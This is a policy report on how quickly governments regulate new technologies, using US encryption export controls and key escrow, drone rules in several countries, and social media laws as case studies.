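By the early 1990s ordinary computers could run strong encryption. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, in 1991. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* says he hurried because senators had proposed language favouring government access to unscrambled messages. Giving the program to Americans was legal, but sending it abroad without a licence was a crime. It spread round the world almost at once. In 1993 the Customs Service opened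 an investigation into PGP's export. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

Officials cared more about mass-market products. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. On April 16, 1993 the White House responded with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that used a strong, secret cipher designed by the NSA. The government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as *key escrow*. Two agencies would each hold half of the key, and investigators would need a court order to get the halves. In February 1994 the Commerce Department adopted the design as a voluntary federal standard, although nearly everyone who submitted comments had opposed it. The government had moved quickly, finishing the standard about two years after AT&T's announcement.

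A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw. Each Clipper conversation began with a block of data from which investigators could recover the key, and the receiving chip would not work until that block passed a 16-bit check. A 16-bit check has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a user could keep generating fake blocks until one passed, and then use the government's strong cipher without investigators being able to recover the key.

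The administration kept the idea but changed the details. In July 1994 it offered to let private companies hold the keys, and in 1996 it renamed the scheme "key recovery", stressing that businesses lose keys and need spares. It also used export licences to persuade companies to develop the scheme. The usual limit for exports was then 40 bits, but from the end of 1996 companies could sell 56-bit products abroad if they promised to develop key recovery within two years. They had to renew their licences every six months by showing progress. More than fifty firms joined an alliance to develop key recovery, though some seem to have joined mainly to get the licences. One member was the encryption company RSA, whose chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in 1997 that key recovery would give the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives".

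President Clinton's order of November 15, 1996 also moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Many of the old conditions moved with it, so the category changed more than the policy did. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the order gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption export policy, and that the usual duty to consider whether foreign firms already sold the same thing did not apply.

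### The courts and the climbdown

Meanwhile, the question that Schwartz had left open in 1977 reached the courts. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and spent years trying to get permission to publish it before suing in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel in California held that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment, and that licensing it was an unconstitutional restraint. After the government moved regulation of encryption to the Commerce Department, she struck down the new rules as well. On May 6, 1999, an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, but in September it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

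Other judges disagreed. Phil Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a diskette of encryption code taken from a published textbook. The State Department allowed the export of the book but refused a licence for the diskette, and a judge in Washington dismissed his suit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code is mostly functional rather than expressive, and an appeals court reversed the ruling in April 2000.

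By then the distinction between paper and disk had become absurd. In March 1998 the American company that had bought PGP announced that a Swiss firm had written its own version of the software from the specifications in Zimmermann's book, which anyone could legally export.

The administration gave way in stages. In September 1998 it allowed 56-bit exports to nearly every country without any promise of key recovery. On September 16, 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to almost anyone outside seven countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism. Companies and privacy groups complained that the draft rules were stricter than the announcement, and the Commerce Department published looser ones in January 2000. A month later it told Bernstein that he could post his code.

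| Government action | Date | Time since public-key cryptography appeared (November 1976) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order on Davida's device | spring 1978 | about 1½ years |
| Voluntary review of papers | 1980 | about 4 years |
| Clipper chip announced | April 1993 | 16 years 5 months |
| Commercial encryption leaves the munitions list | November 1996 | 20 years |
| Most export limits lifted | January 2000 | 23 years 2 months |

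The revision time was therefore at least twenty years, or slightly less counting some narrow exemptions in the early 1990s for products such as smart cards. NIH made its first major revision to the recombinant DNA rules in two and a half years. Officials had been able to apply the munitions list to cryptography immediately, without having to ask whether a rule meant for military hardware suited software that anyone could copy.

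### Why key escrow failed

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin doubt this. None of the 11 people involved in the dispute whom they interviewed, including former officials from the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House, named the flaw as decisive. The government also went on promoting key escrow for more than three years after Blaze published. The two accounts mostly concern different things. Blaze discredited a chip that was already unpopular, but the key escrow policy lasted longer than the chip and needs its own explanation.

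PGP probably did not cause the White House to end the policy. People who remember PGP, including its admirers, agree that it was too hard for most people to use, and Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, described it as "background noise". In an earlier study, Pednekar-Magal and Shields credited Congress, arguing that it would have killed the policy if the White House had not, but Congress was deadlocked. In 1999 five House committees approved five versions of a bill to free encryption exports, two of which would have allowed strict controls to continue.

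Jarvis and Martin think industry was decisive. Microsoft and others argued that foreign customers would never buy products to which Washington held a key, so the policy would hand the market to foreign competitors. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel in the early 1990s, thinks nobody examined this claim closely. He suggests that keys for products sold in Turkey could have stayed there under Turkish court orders, but "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". Other governments soon made the claim more credible. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October.

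This explanation fits the timing better than the alternatives, since officials lost heart in late 1997. But the evidence is limited. Fewer than a quarter of the 55 people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to talk, they were recalling events more than twenty years old, and several had been lobbyists or executives with a reason to think lobbying worked. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and called the court rulings the main cause. McConnell replies, in effect, that the briefings his group sent to the president never mentioned the cases.

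The courts may have mattered more in ending export controls than in ending key escrow. Jarvis and Martin follow the lawsuits only up to late 1997. The strongest ruling against the government came in May 1999, and the wider liberalisation followed four months later. The new rules gave the appeals court a reason to send Bernstein's case back without deciding it. No document on the record shows that officials changed the rules to avoid a final judgment, but they had plenty to lose from one.

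### What the controls cost and what they bought

The controls applied only to exports, and Americans could use any encryption they liked. But most companies did not want to build two versions of a product, so the export limit also weakened what they sold at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that in January 1997 somebody broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The same equipment would have needed about 26 years for a 56-bit key, because 16 extra bits multiply the work by 65,536. But before the end of the decade, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had helped to break a 56-bit key in less than a day.

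Foreign firms were meanwhile selling encryption to customers whom the policy kept American firms from supplying. A 1997 survey counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002 if it continued. The policy did not last that long, so the forecast cannot be tested.

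Some of the harm from the export controls appeared fifteen years after officials repealed them in 2000. To comply with the rules in the 1990s, software makers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" modes into the system that secures web connections, and many servers went on accepting those modes long after anybody needed them. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which somebody who can intercept a connection tricks a modern browser and server into using a weak RSA key, then breaks the key. Two months later another attack, Logjam, did the same to the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Programmers who never removed the old code share the blame, but the weak modes existed only because the government had demanded them.

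The agencies had a serious case for controlling encryption, although RAND has warned against copying encryption governance for AI. The FBI argued in a classified 1992 report that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals whom no court order could reach. Supporters of the controls knew that strong products existed abroad, but argued that few people used them and that slowing their spread was worthwhile even if stopping it was impossible. According to Baker, the NSA worried little about amateurs and small firms because it expected their programs to contain mistakes it could exploit. Its main concern was that big companies would build strong encryption into their products by default, and the policy may have delayed that by several useful years.

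It is hard to say how useful this was. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and defended Clipper, recalls that the bureau "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto" at the time. Baker says that the NSA was right in the long run, and that criminals and terrorists now use encryption that nobody can break. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, came to think that liberalisation could help intelligence, because foreigners would buy encryption from somebody and it was better that they buy American products, which the government understood.

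The agencies also found other ways to read encrypted messages. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence international standards. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had engineered a flaw in one such standard, for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. A British document of 2010 dated the effort to "the past decade", which would mean it began around the time the export controls ended. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency turned to secrecy because it had lost the public dispute over encryption. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

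### Apple, Europe and the argument that came back

Britain has revived the dispute using a law that is also older than the product it affects. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give a company a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to maintain the ability to hand over data. Several years later Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to a customer's cloud storage on the customer's own devices, so that Apple cannot read the files even under a court order. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that the Home Office had served Apple with a notice, and in February Apple withdrew the feature from British users.

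Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges hearing the case, describe what followed. The government at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported a new order that September. Apple's first claim lapsed because of a "change of circumstances", and the company brought a second in July 2026.

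On November 19, 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, after nearly two years of official refusals to say so. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports a government spokesperson's defence that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and "the online world is no different". On this account, the notice only asks Apple to keep an ability it already had. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The order worked in one sense, since Apple again holds the keys to British users' files. But everybody in Britain lost the protection, and for most of that time ministers would not admit to Parliament that there was anything to debate.

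The European Union has been more cautious. The Commission promised a "technology roadmap" for 2026 on how police could read encrypted data without weakening security, and it plans to give Europol, the EU's police agency, new decryption tools from 2030. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* found no sign in the plan of a law that would force companies to break encryption. Security specialists still doubt that the roadmap's goal is achievable. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, reports that one of them got much applause for comparing it to a roadmap for a square that is also round.

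In July 2026 EU governments extended until 2028 a temporary scheme that lets messaging services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the scheme exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, where only the people in a conversation hold the keys. The European Parliament had voted for that exemption two weeks earlier.

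### Governments as standard-setters

Governments have had an easier time when they helped to make encryption stronger. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets federal standards, began an open competition to replace DES, and it chose a winner in October 2000. Critics had complained since the 1970s that the DES key was too short, so the government took more than twenty years to respond to the danger of weak encryption, though it had responded immediately to the danger of strong encryption.

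NIST started earlier on the next threat, quantum computers, which exploit quantum physics to solve certain problems very quickly. A sufficiently large one could break both RSA and Diffie–Hellman. Nobody has built one that large, but a spy can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them if one is built. NIST asked cryptographers for quantum-resistant designs in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. It continued to examine more candidates for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

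One of those candidates, HAWK, had survived two years of expert scrutiny. On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, an attack that one researcher and an AI model had worked out in about 60 hours for about $100,000. It halved HAWK's effective key strength, which is much worse than halving the attacker's work, because each lost bit halves that work again. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026). Nobody had to patch a product or notify a customer, because NIST had published the design for experts to attack before anybody relied on it.

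## Comparison across countries: drones

The cryptography record comes mostly from the United States, so it can't show how much of the delay was due to American institutions. Drones allow a better comparison because governments faced similar drones at about the same time. In early 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small ready-to-fly drone that cost less than $1,000, and hobbyists in most rich countries were soon flying it or something like it. If one government took months to regulate these drones and another took years, the technology can't be the reason.

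Something other than institutions could still explain the difference. One country may have had a frightening incident that others did not, and some aviation laws already covered small drones. Governments also copied each other. The American, German and EU rules all have a 250-gram threshold, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so they are not independent experiments. The places compared here are also all rich and have capable aviation authorities. The Global Governance Institute's *Do You Know What’s in Your Skies?* warns that weaker national capacity elsewhere could leave loopholes for criminals.

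A reasonable warning date is December 20, 2013, when Clarke and Bennett Moses (2013), in *The Regulation of Civilian Drones' Impacts on Public Safety*, described drones as a threat to people and property even in normal operation, and a greater one when the equipment or data link fails. As early as 2004, an American study had discussed how unmanned aircraft might share civil airspace, but that was well before consumers could buy drones.

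Some officials had already acted by 2013. According to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), the FAA published voluntary guidelines for model aircraft in 1981 and announced in 2007 that commercial drones were subject to mandatory rules. Reaction time is therefore not very informative here, and rule time for hobbyists' drones is a more useful measure because hobbyists were the new problem.

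### Four American rules

In February 2012 Congress told the FAA to open the national airspace to civil drones by September 30, 2015. The same law barred the agency from making any rule about model aircraft that met five conditions, such as flying purely for recreation and giving way to crewed aircraft. The FAA missed the deadline, and its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes the agency as working toward full integration.

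Meanwhile hobbyists were buying drones in large numbers. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) counted 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. In July 2015 a drone near a California wildfire kept firefighting aircraft away for 20 minutes. Officers there estimated that they could otherwise have stopped the fire at under 100 acres. But reports rose roughly in line with the number of drones. The agency thought 200,000 model drones had flown in 2014 and expected Americans to buy another 1.6 million in 2015, so owners were probably no more reckless than before.

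On October 19, 2015, the US government announced that small drones, like other aircraft, had to be registered. The rule was published on December 16 and took effect five days later, just before Christmas. The FAA expected half of the year's sales to come in the last quarter.

American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them before issuing the final version, a procedure called *notice-and-comment rulemaking*. They can skip it for "good cause", and the FAA did so for drone registration, arguing that waiting would expose the public to a surge of untrained pilots. The FAA also had little to decide, because the law already required owners to register aircraft and the agency only had to replace a paper system designed for aeroplanes with a website. It projected that using the paper system for drones would cost more than $775 million over five years. Hobbyists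 paid $5 each to register, and no airline or manufacturer had much reason to oppose the rule.

John Taylor, a hobbyist representing himself, challenged the registration rule in court. On May 19, 2017, the D.C. Circuit struck it down for model aircraft because Congress had forbidden such rules in 2012. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote. About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by then, according to *That Won't Fly*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye. Congress restored the rule that December in a defence bill.

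The rule failed in court because the FAA lacked the authority to make it, and another year of public comment would not have changed that. The agency had already received comments about the 2012 prohibition and rejected them. With more time, it might have asked Congress to change the law first. After the court ruled against the agency, Congress changed the law in less than seven months.

The agency's other drone rules went through the full procedure. Part 107, which covers commercial flights and any hobby flights outside the 2012 exemption, lets people who pass a test fly drones under 55 pounds by day and within sight. Before it took effect in August 2016, businesses needed individual exemptions. Taylor challenged this rule too, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), partly because it did not apply to hobbyists covered by the 2012 exemption.

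The next rule, Remote ID, requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location to nearby receivers. The fourth rule would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which delivery companies and pipeline inspectors want.

| Rule | Proposed or announced | Final rule published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | October 19, 2015 | December 16, 2015 | 58 days |
| Part 107 | February 23, 2015 | June 28, 2016 | 16 months |
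| Remote ID | December 31, 2019 | January 15, 2021 | 12½ months |
| Flights beyond sight | August 7, 2025 | not yet, as of December 3, 2026 | nearly 16 months so far |

The table leaves out the longest part of the process, the time before a rule is proposed. The FAA proposed Part 107 three years after the 2012 Act. An advisory committee reported on Remote ID in September 2017, and the agency proposed a rule 27 months later. Another committee reported on flights beyond the operator's sight in March 2022, and the proposal came 41 months later. In all three cases, more than two-thirds of the time had passed before the public saw a draft. Most of the delay therefore came before public comment, which is often blamed for slow American rules. The prospect of comment may still have caused some of the earlier delay, because an agency that expects thousands of comments and a lawsuit will draft cautiously.

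### Why the last rule is late

Under a 2024 law, the FAA had four months to propose the rule on flights beyond sight and another 16 months to finish it. It missed the first deadline by almost a year. The second falls on December 7, 2026. Four days beforehand, Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the text was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July 10. President Trump had ordered a faster schedule in June 2025. The FAA missed the deadline under that order, whether it fell on February 1, 2026, as the drone news site DroneXL (2026) says, or in March or April, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) had said.

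The draft attracted nearly 3,100 comments (Huber 2025, *Part 108*), and the FAA must give reasoned answers to the significant ones (DLA Piper). Many of the comments concern a real conflict between drones and small aircraft, which often fly without equipment that broadcasts their position. A drone has trouble avoiding an aircraft it can't detect. The FAA proposed that crewed aircraft without such equipment should sometimes give way to drones, except in places such as airport approaches and the busiest airspace. Pilots have always expected unmanned aircraft to give way to them. DroneXL calls the proposal the most contested provision in the draft, and the FAA reopened comments on it in January 2026.

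Registration was a case of regulatory lag, but the rule on flights beyond sight is mainly a case of regulatory delay, because companies are waiting for permission. They currently rely on case-by-case waivers, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Waiting hurts companies that want to deliver parcels, while a bad rule could cause a mid-air collision, so the FAA has a good reason to be slower here. That doesn't mean it needed to be this slow. The agency has years of experience with exemptions to draw on, and it reports more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

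### Japan, Britain and the European Union

On April 22, 2015, staff found a drone carrying a container of radioactive sand on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. A man protesting against nuclear power had landed it there almost two weeks earlier. Japan had no specific law against flying a small drone over the building. Parliament amended the Aeronautical Act in September, and the new rules took effect 232 days after the discovery, on December 10.

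Japan's first drone law restricted flights near airports, over densely populated areas and at 150 metres or higher. It also restricted flying at night, flying out of sight and dropping things. Offenders faced fines of up to 500,000 yen, or about $4,500. A second law, in 2016, protected government buildings and nuclear plants.

Japan's first binding rule for hobby drones came into force eleven days before the American one. It restricted where and how people could fly, while the American rule only required owners to register. Japan did not require registration until June 2022. In December 2022, it began allowing certified drones with licensed pilots to fly out of sight over populated areas. The United States still has no general rule for such flights.

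Japan's institutions probably helped it move quickly. The transport ministry drafted the bill it would later enforce, and the governing coalition controlled both houses of parliament. An incident at the prime minister's office also added urgency, and with only one case it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

Britain acted earlier still. From 2010, its air navigation rules required operators of small unmanned aircraft to keep them in sight and to get permission for some flights with cameras. In April 2014, before Japan or the United States had a binding rule for hobbyists, a British court fined a man £800 for flying a drone over a nuclear submarine site. In July 2018 the government banned drones within a kilometre of an airport.

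None of this prevented the closure of Gatwick, London's second airport. Between December 19 and 21, 2018, reported drone sightings disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police arrested a couple, but released them without charge and later paid them compensation. The police never found a culprit. Some people doubt there was a drone at all, although the police considered many witnesses credible.

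The UK government responded quickly where it only needed to change an existing order. In March 2019, twelve weeks after the Gatwick closure, it extended the no-fly zones around airports to roughly five kilometres. Compulsory registration began that November, but Parliament had approved it before the closure. New police powers to make operators land and to search for drones needed an Act of Parliament, which did not pass until April 2021, 28 months after the closure.

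The European Union took much longer. The Commission set out its plans in April 2014, but EU law then covered only drones heavier than 150 kilograms and left the rest to national governments. Lawmakers first had to give the Union authority over all drones, which they did in 2018. The detailed rules followed in May 2019 and took effect on December 31, 2020.

| Jurisdiction | First binding rule for ordinary hobby drones | Rule time from December 2013 |
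|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | January 2010 | none, because the rule came first |
| Japan | December 10, 2015 | just under 2 years |
| United States | December 21, 2015 (void for hobbyists from May to December 2017) | 2 years |
| European Union, common rules | December 31, 2020 | 7 years |

The last row is a little misleading, because Europe had some national drone rules during those seven years. Germany, for example, introduced its own in 2017, requiring a label with the owner's name on drones over 250 grams and a certificate of knowledge for those over 2 kilograms. The seven years are how long it took to agree on one system for more than two dozen countries.

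That system has an advantage over the 2012 American law because it sorts flights by risk. Low-risk flights below 120 metres need no permission, riskier ones need authorisation, and the riskiest need certification much like that for crewed aircraft. Whether the pilot is paid hardly matters. The American law depended on the purpose of the flight, so the same drone on the same route might be exempt when flown for fun and regulated when flown for work. Taylor's lawsuit succeeded because of that distinction. Congress repealed the exemption in 2018 and replaced it with a narrower one.

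### What the comparative studies add

Few scholars have compared drone rules systematically. *Safety and privacy regulations for unmanned aerial vehicles* (Lee, Hess and Heldeweg, 2022) compares the rules in the United States, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, then looks at how governments handle driverless cars and smart electricity meters. It draws on 183 records, narrowed from about 1,000 that came from two academic databases, laws and other official documents. It leaves out China because data were hard to get, which is a serious gap because the drone maker DJI is Chinese.

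The study found that regulators cared much more about safety than privacy. The FAA explicitly excluded privacy from its rules and left it to the states, and Japan's aviation authority did not discuss it. The EU relied on its general data protection law. Germany went further and banned many drones that could record from flying over homes. The study's ten recommendations included compulsory accident reports and a way for residents to opt out of being recorded.

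This is probably because governments gave the job of regulating drones to aviation agencies, which know how to prevent crashes but have no particular expertise in people photographing their neighbours. Assigning the new technology to an existing agency helped governments address crashes early but led them to overlook privacy.

The study contains errors that matter to anyone using it to rank countries by strictness, though they do not undermine its finding about privacy. It states that only Japan penalised people for breaking drone rules, but breaking the American registration rule could bring up to three years in prison. It also gives the maximum weight for commercial drones in the United States as 0.55 pounds, when the limit was 55 pounds. The study compares the content of rules and does not measure how long governments took to write them.

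*Case studies on agile regulatory governance to harness innovation* (Hernández and Amaral, 2022), an OECD working paper, covers civilian drones and products made from renewable biological materials. It presents the two cases as evidence for putting the OECD's recommendation on agile regulation into practice. The drone case illustrates the approach, but two cases can't test whether governments that follow it do better than those that don't.

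### Whether the rules worked

Nobody knows how many American drone owners comply with registration. By May 2017, 760,000 hobbyists had registered, and the FAA had expected Americans to buy 3.5 million hobby drones in 2015 and 2016. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because hobbyists register once for all their drones, drones of 250 grams or less are exempt, and the sales figures were forecasts. Four years after the registration rule, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an audit of the FAA's enforcement by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that safety inspectors struggled to get key information for their investigations. It recommended that the FAA collect the data needed to judge whether its enforcement worked.

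Remote ID was supposed to help by letting police identify a drone in the air. The FAA required manufacturers to build it in from September 2022 and operators to use it from September 2023, then announced that it might overlook violations until March 16, 2024. More than three years passed between the final rule and full enforcement, about as long as the agency had taken to write the rule after its committee reported.

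Police then had trouble using Remote ID. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that local forces knew little about it and had received no guidance on it from the FAA. An officer who picked up a drone's number still had to ask one of 25 FAA agents nationwide who owned it, and an answer typically took up to 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies GAO asked said this was too slow. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were building software to give police direct access, but neither had a timetable.

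The FAA first wanted drones to send their location over the internet as well as by local radio, but it dropped the internet requirement after running into unanticipated difficulties. This simplified the rule and let the FAA finish it sooner. However, commercial operators told GAO that local radio could not provide the real-time data needed for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, a problem the FAA left for a later rule.

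Drone sightings near airports are a rough measure of safety. The FAA received an average of 103 reports a month in 2015, and it has continued to receive more than 100 a month from around airports. Since there are now many more drones, this could mean that drone pilots are behaving better. It could also mean very little, because sightings are unconfirmed and people can mistake a balloon or a bird for a drone. Serious incidents still happen. In January 2025 a hobbyist's drone tore a hole in the wing of a plane fighting fires in Los Angeles, a danger the FAA had cited ten years earlier.

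Registration and Remote ID mostly work on people willing to be identified. Somebody planning an attack can build a drone without a transmitter. Justice Department officials still see a use for Remote ID, because it could help police set aside the registered drones at a stadium and concentrate on the others. That would be valuable only if nearly all ordinary owners complied, and the data on compliance are missing.

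Stopping a hostile drone requires different powers, and these have come later almost everywhere. American law treats drones as aircraft, which gave the FAA authority over them but also made destroying one a federal crime, so a police officer who brought down a drone risked prosecution. Congress gave the Justice Department and Homeland Security an exemption in 2018. It did not extend the powers to state and local police, who are usually first on the scene, until December 2025, and then only to officers with approved training.

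Europe's experience was similar. In September and October 2025, drone sightings closed airports in Copenhagen, Oslo and Munich, nearly seven years after the Gatwick closure and almost five years after the common rules took effect. Those rules prohibited flying drones there. Within days of the Munich closure, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down.

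## Comparison across countries: social media

Social media poses several dangers that became apparent years apart, and researchers still disagree about how serious some of them are, whereas nobody disputed that a drone could hit an aircraft. A single warning date would be arbitrary, so government response times need to be measured separately for each danger.

Social media companies knew about hate speech early. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) reports that YouTube had banned it by 2006 and Facebook by 2012. But it took a more specific problem to get a government to act. In August 2015, as large numbers of refugees arrived in Germany and abuse of them spread online, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, publicly demanded that the companies enforce the existing law. August 2015 is a reasonable starting date for measuring responses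 to hate speech, but it makes governments look faster, since starting in 2006 would add nine years to every figure.

In a foreign influence operation, a state uses fake accounts or paid posters to sway opinion in another country. These operations became a public issue in January 2017, when American intelligence agencies published their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Whether the interference changed any votes is still disputed.

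Harm to children is the hardest harm to put a date on. In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report that warned of cyberbullying and "Facebook depression" among teenagers, but many researchers thought the evidence was thin. Some of the stronger evidence since then concerns university students. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) cites economists who used Facebook's staggered arrival on American campuses to show that it harmed students' mental health, though this doesn't settle how Instagram affects 13-year-olds. Many politicians took notice only in September 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on teenagers. Counting from then instead of March 2011 would cut Australia's rule time from nearly 15 years to just over four.

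| Harm and start of the clock | First binding rule | Rule time |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, August 2015 | Germany, January 2018 | 2 years 4 months |
| | European Union, August 2023 | 8 years |
| | United Kingdom, March 2025 | 9 years 7 months |
| Foreign influence operations, January 2017 | European Union, August 2023 | 6 years 8 months |
| | United Kingdom, March 2025 | 8 years 2 months |
| Harm to children, March 2011 | European Union, August 2023 | 12 years 5 months |
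| | United Kingdom, July 2025 | 14 years 4 months |
| | Australia, December 2025 | 14 years 8 months |

The table has no row for the United States because no federal law penalises platforms for any of these three harms. The figure for Australia is a little unfair to Australia because its online safety regulator has been able to order platforms to remove cyberbullying aimed at children since 2015. For bullying alone, the rule time was about four years.

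### Four routes to a law

Counting from a government's first formal proposal avoids the argument about warnings, and the differences are still large.

| Law | First formal proposal | Passed | Duties apply | Proposal to last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act | March 27, 2017 | June 30, 2017 | January 1, 2018 | 9 months |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | October 11, 2017 | October 26, 2023 | March 17, 2025 (illegal content); July 25, 2025 (children) | 7 years 9 months |
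| European Union, Digital Services Act | December 15, 2020 | October 19, 2022 | August 2023 (largest platforms); February 17, 2024 (all) | 3 years 2 months |
| Australia, minimum age of 16 | November 21, 2024 | November 29, 2024 | December 10, 2025 | 12½ months |

Germany tried cooperation first. In December 2015 Facebook, Twitter and Google signed a code of conduct promising to remove hate speech promptly. From July 2016 to February 2017 the youth-protection body jugendschutz.net tested whether the platforms deleted criminal posts that users reported. Facebook deleted 39% of them and Twitter 1%, according to the fact-checking site Mimikama. Justice Minister Heiko Maas then drafted a law. The government notified the European Commission of the draft on March 27, 2017, according to a letter to the Commission from the FDP, a liberal party. The governing parties introduced the bill on May 16,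 and the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2017) dates the Bundestag's vote to June 30, 45 days later.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. When a user complained about a post, the network had 24 hours to remove it if it was plainly illegal and seven days in harder cases. Networks also had to publish regular reports and name a contact in Germany. Fines could reach €50 million, but only for systematic failures, not for a single wrong decision.

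The Act covered only posts that the criminal code already prohibited, which probably explains much of why it passed so quickly. Parliament did not have to decide which speech to prohibit, just as the FAA did not have to decide whether owners should register aircraft. The federal election due that September also gave the coalition a deadline, and MediaWrites (2017) links the Act to worries about false stories in the American election of 2016.

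Britain attempted a much broader law and took far longer. Its Green Paper, a consultation document, came out in the same year as the German law. A more detailed plan followed in April 2019, a draft bill in May 2021 and the bill itself in March 2022. Four prime ministers held office during this process. Ministers spent much of the final stage arguing over whether platforms should have duties about posts that were legal but harmful to adults, and dropped most of those proposed duties in late 2022. After the Act passed, platforms had no safety duties until Ofcom, the communications regulator, had written codes of practice, which took another 17 months for illegal content and 21 for protecting children.

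The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has no 24-hour deadline, largely replaced the German law in 2024. It requires the largest platforms and search engines, those that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month, to study and reduce the risks their services create. These risks include illegal content, damage to elections and harm to minors, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

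Australia's parliament passed its age limit in about a week, and the Senate committee that examined the bill accepted public submissions for one day. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, but does not specify them. The government had commissioned a trial of age-checking technology, but the final report came out nine months after the vote. Lawmakers gave platforms a year to prepare, which accounts for most of the interval in the table.

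### The American shield

In 1996, eight years before Facebook launched, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and over their decisions to take posts down. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) points out that Section 230 does not require platforms to moderate anything or to show that their moderation works.

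Congress first significantly narrowed Section 230's protection for platforms in April 2018, for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. That was 22 years after the law passed, slightly longer than the United States took to loosen its encryption controls. Unlike encryption firms, which wanted their rule changed, platforms had strong reasons to keep Section 230.

Broader bills have stalled. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take care that their design did not harm minors, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before the session ended. The First Amendment is part of the obstacle. It protects most hate speech, so Congress could not have copied the German law.

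The Take It Down Act shows that Congress could act when a harm was narrow and hardly anybody defended it. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Journalists were reporting on AI-made pornography of real women by December 2017. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, after a Texas teenager made fake nude pictures of his classmates. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, almost seven and a half years after those first reports but only eleven months after the bill was introduced. Platforms then had a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that people could use false requests to take down legal material.

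### Whether the German law reduced hate

NetzDG is the best-studied of these laws, partly because it is the oldest and partly because researchers could still collect tweets in bulk when it took effect.

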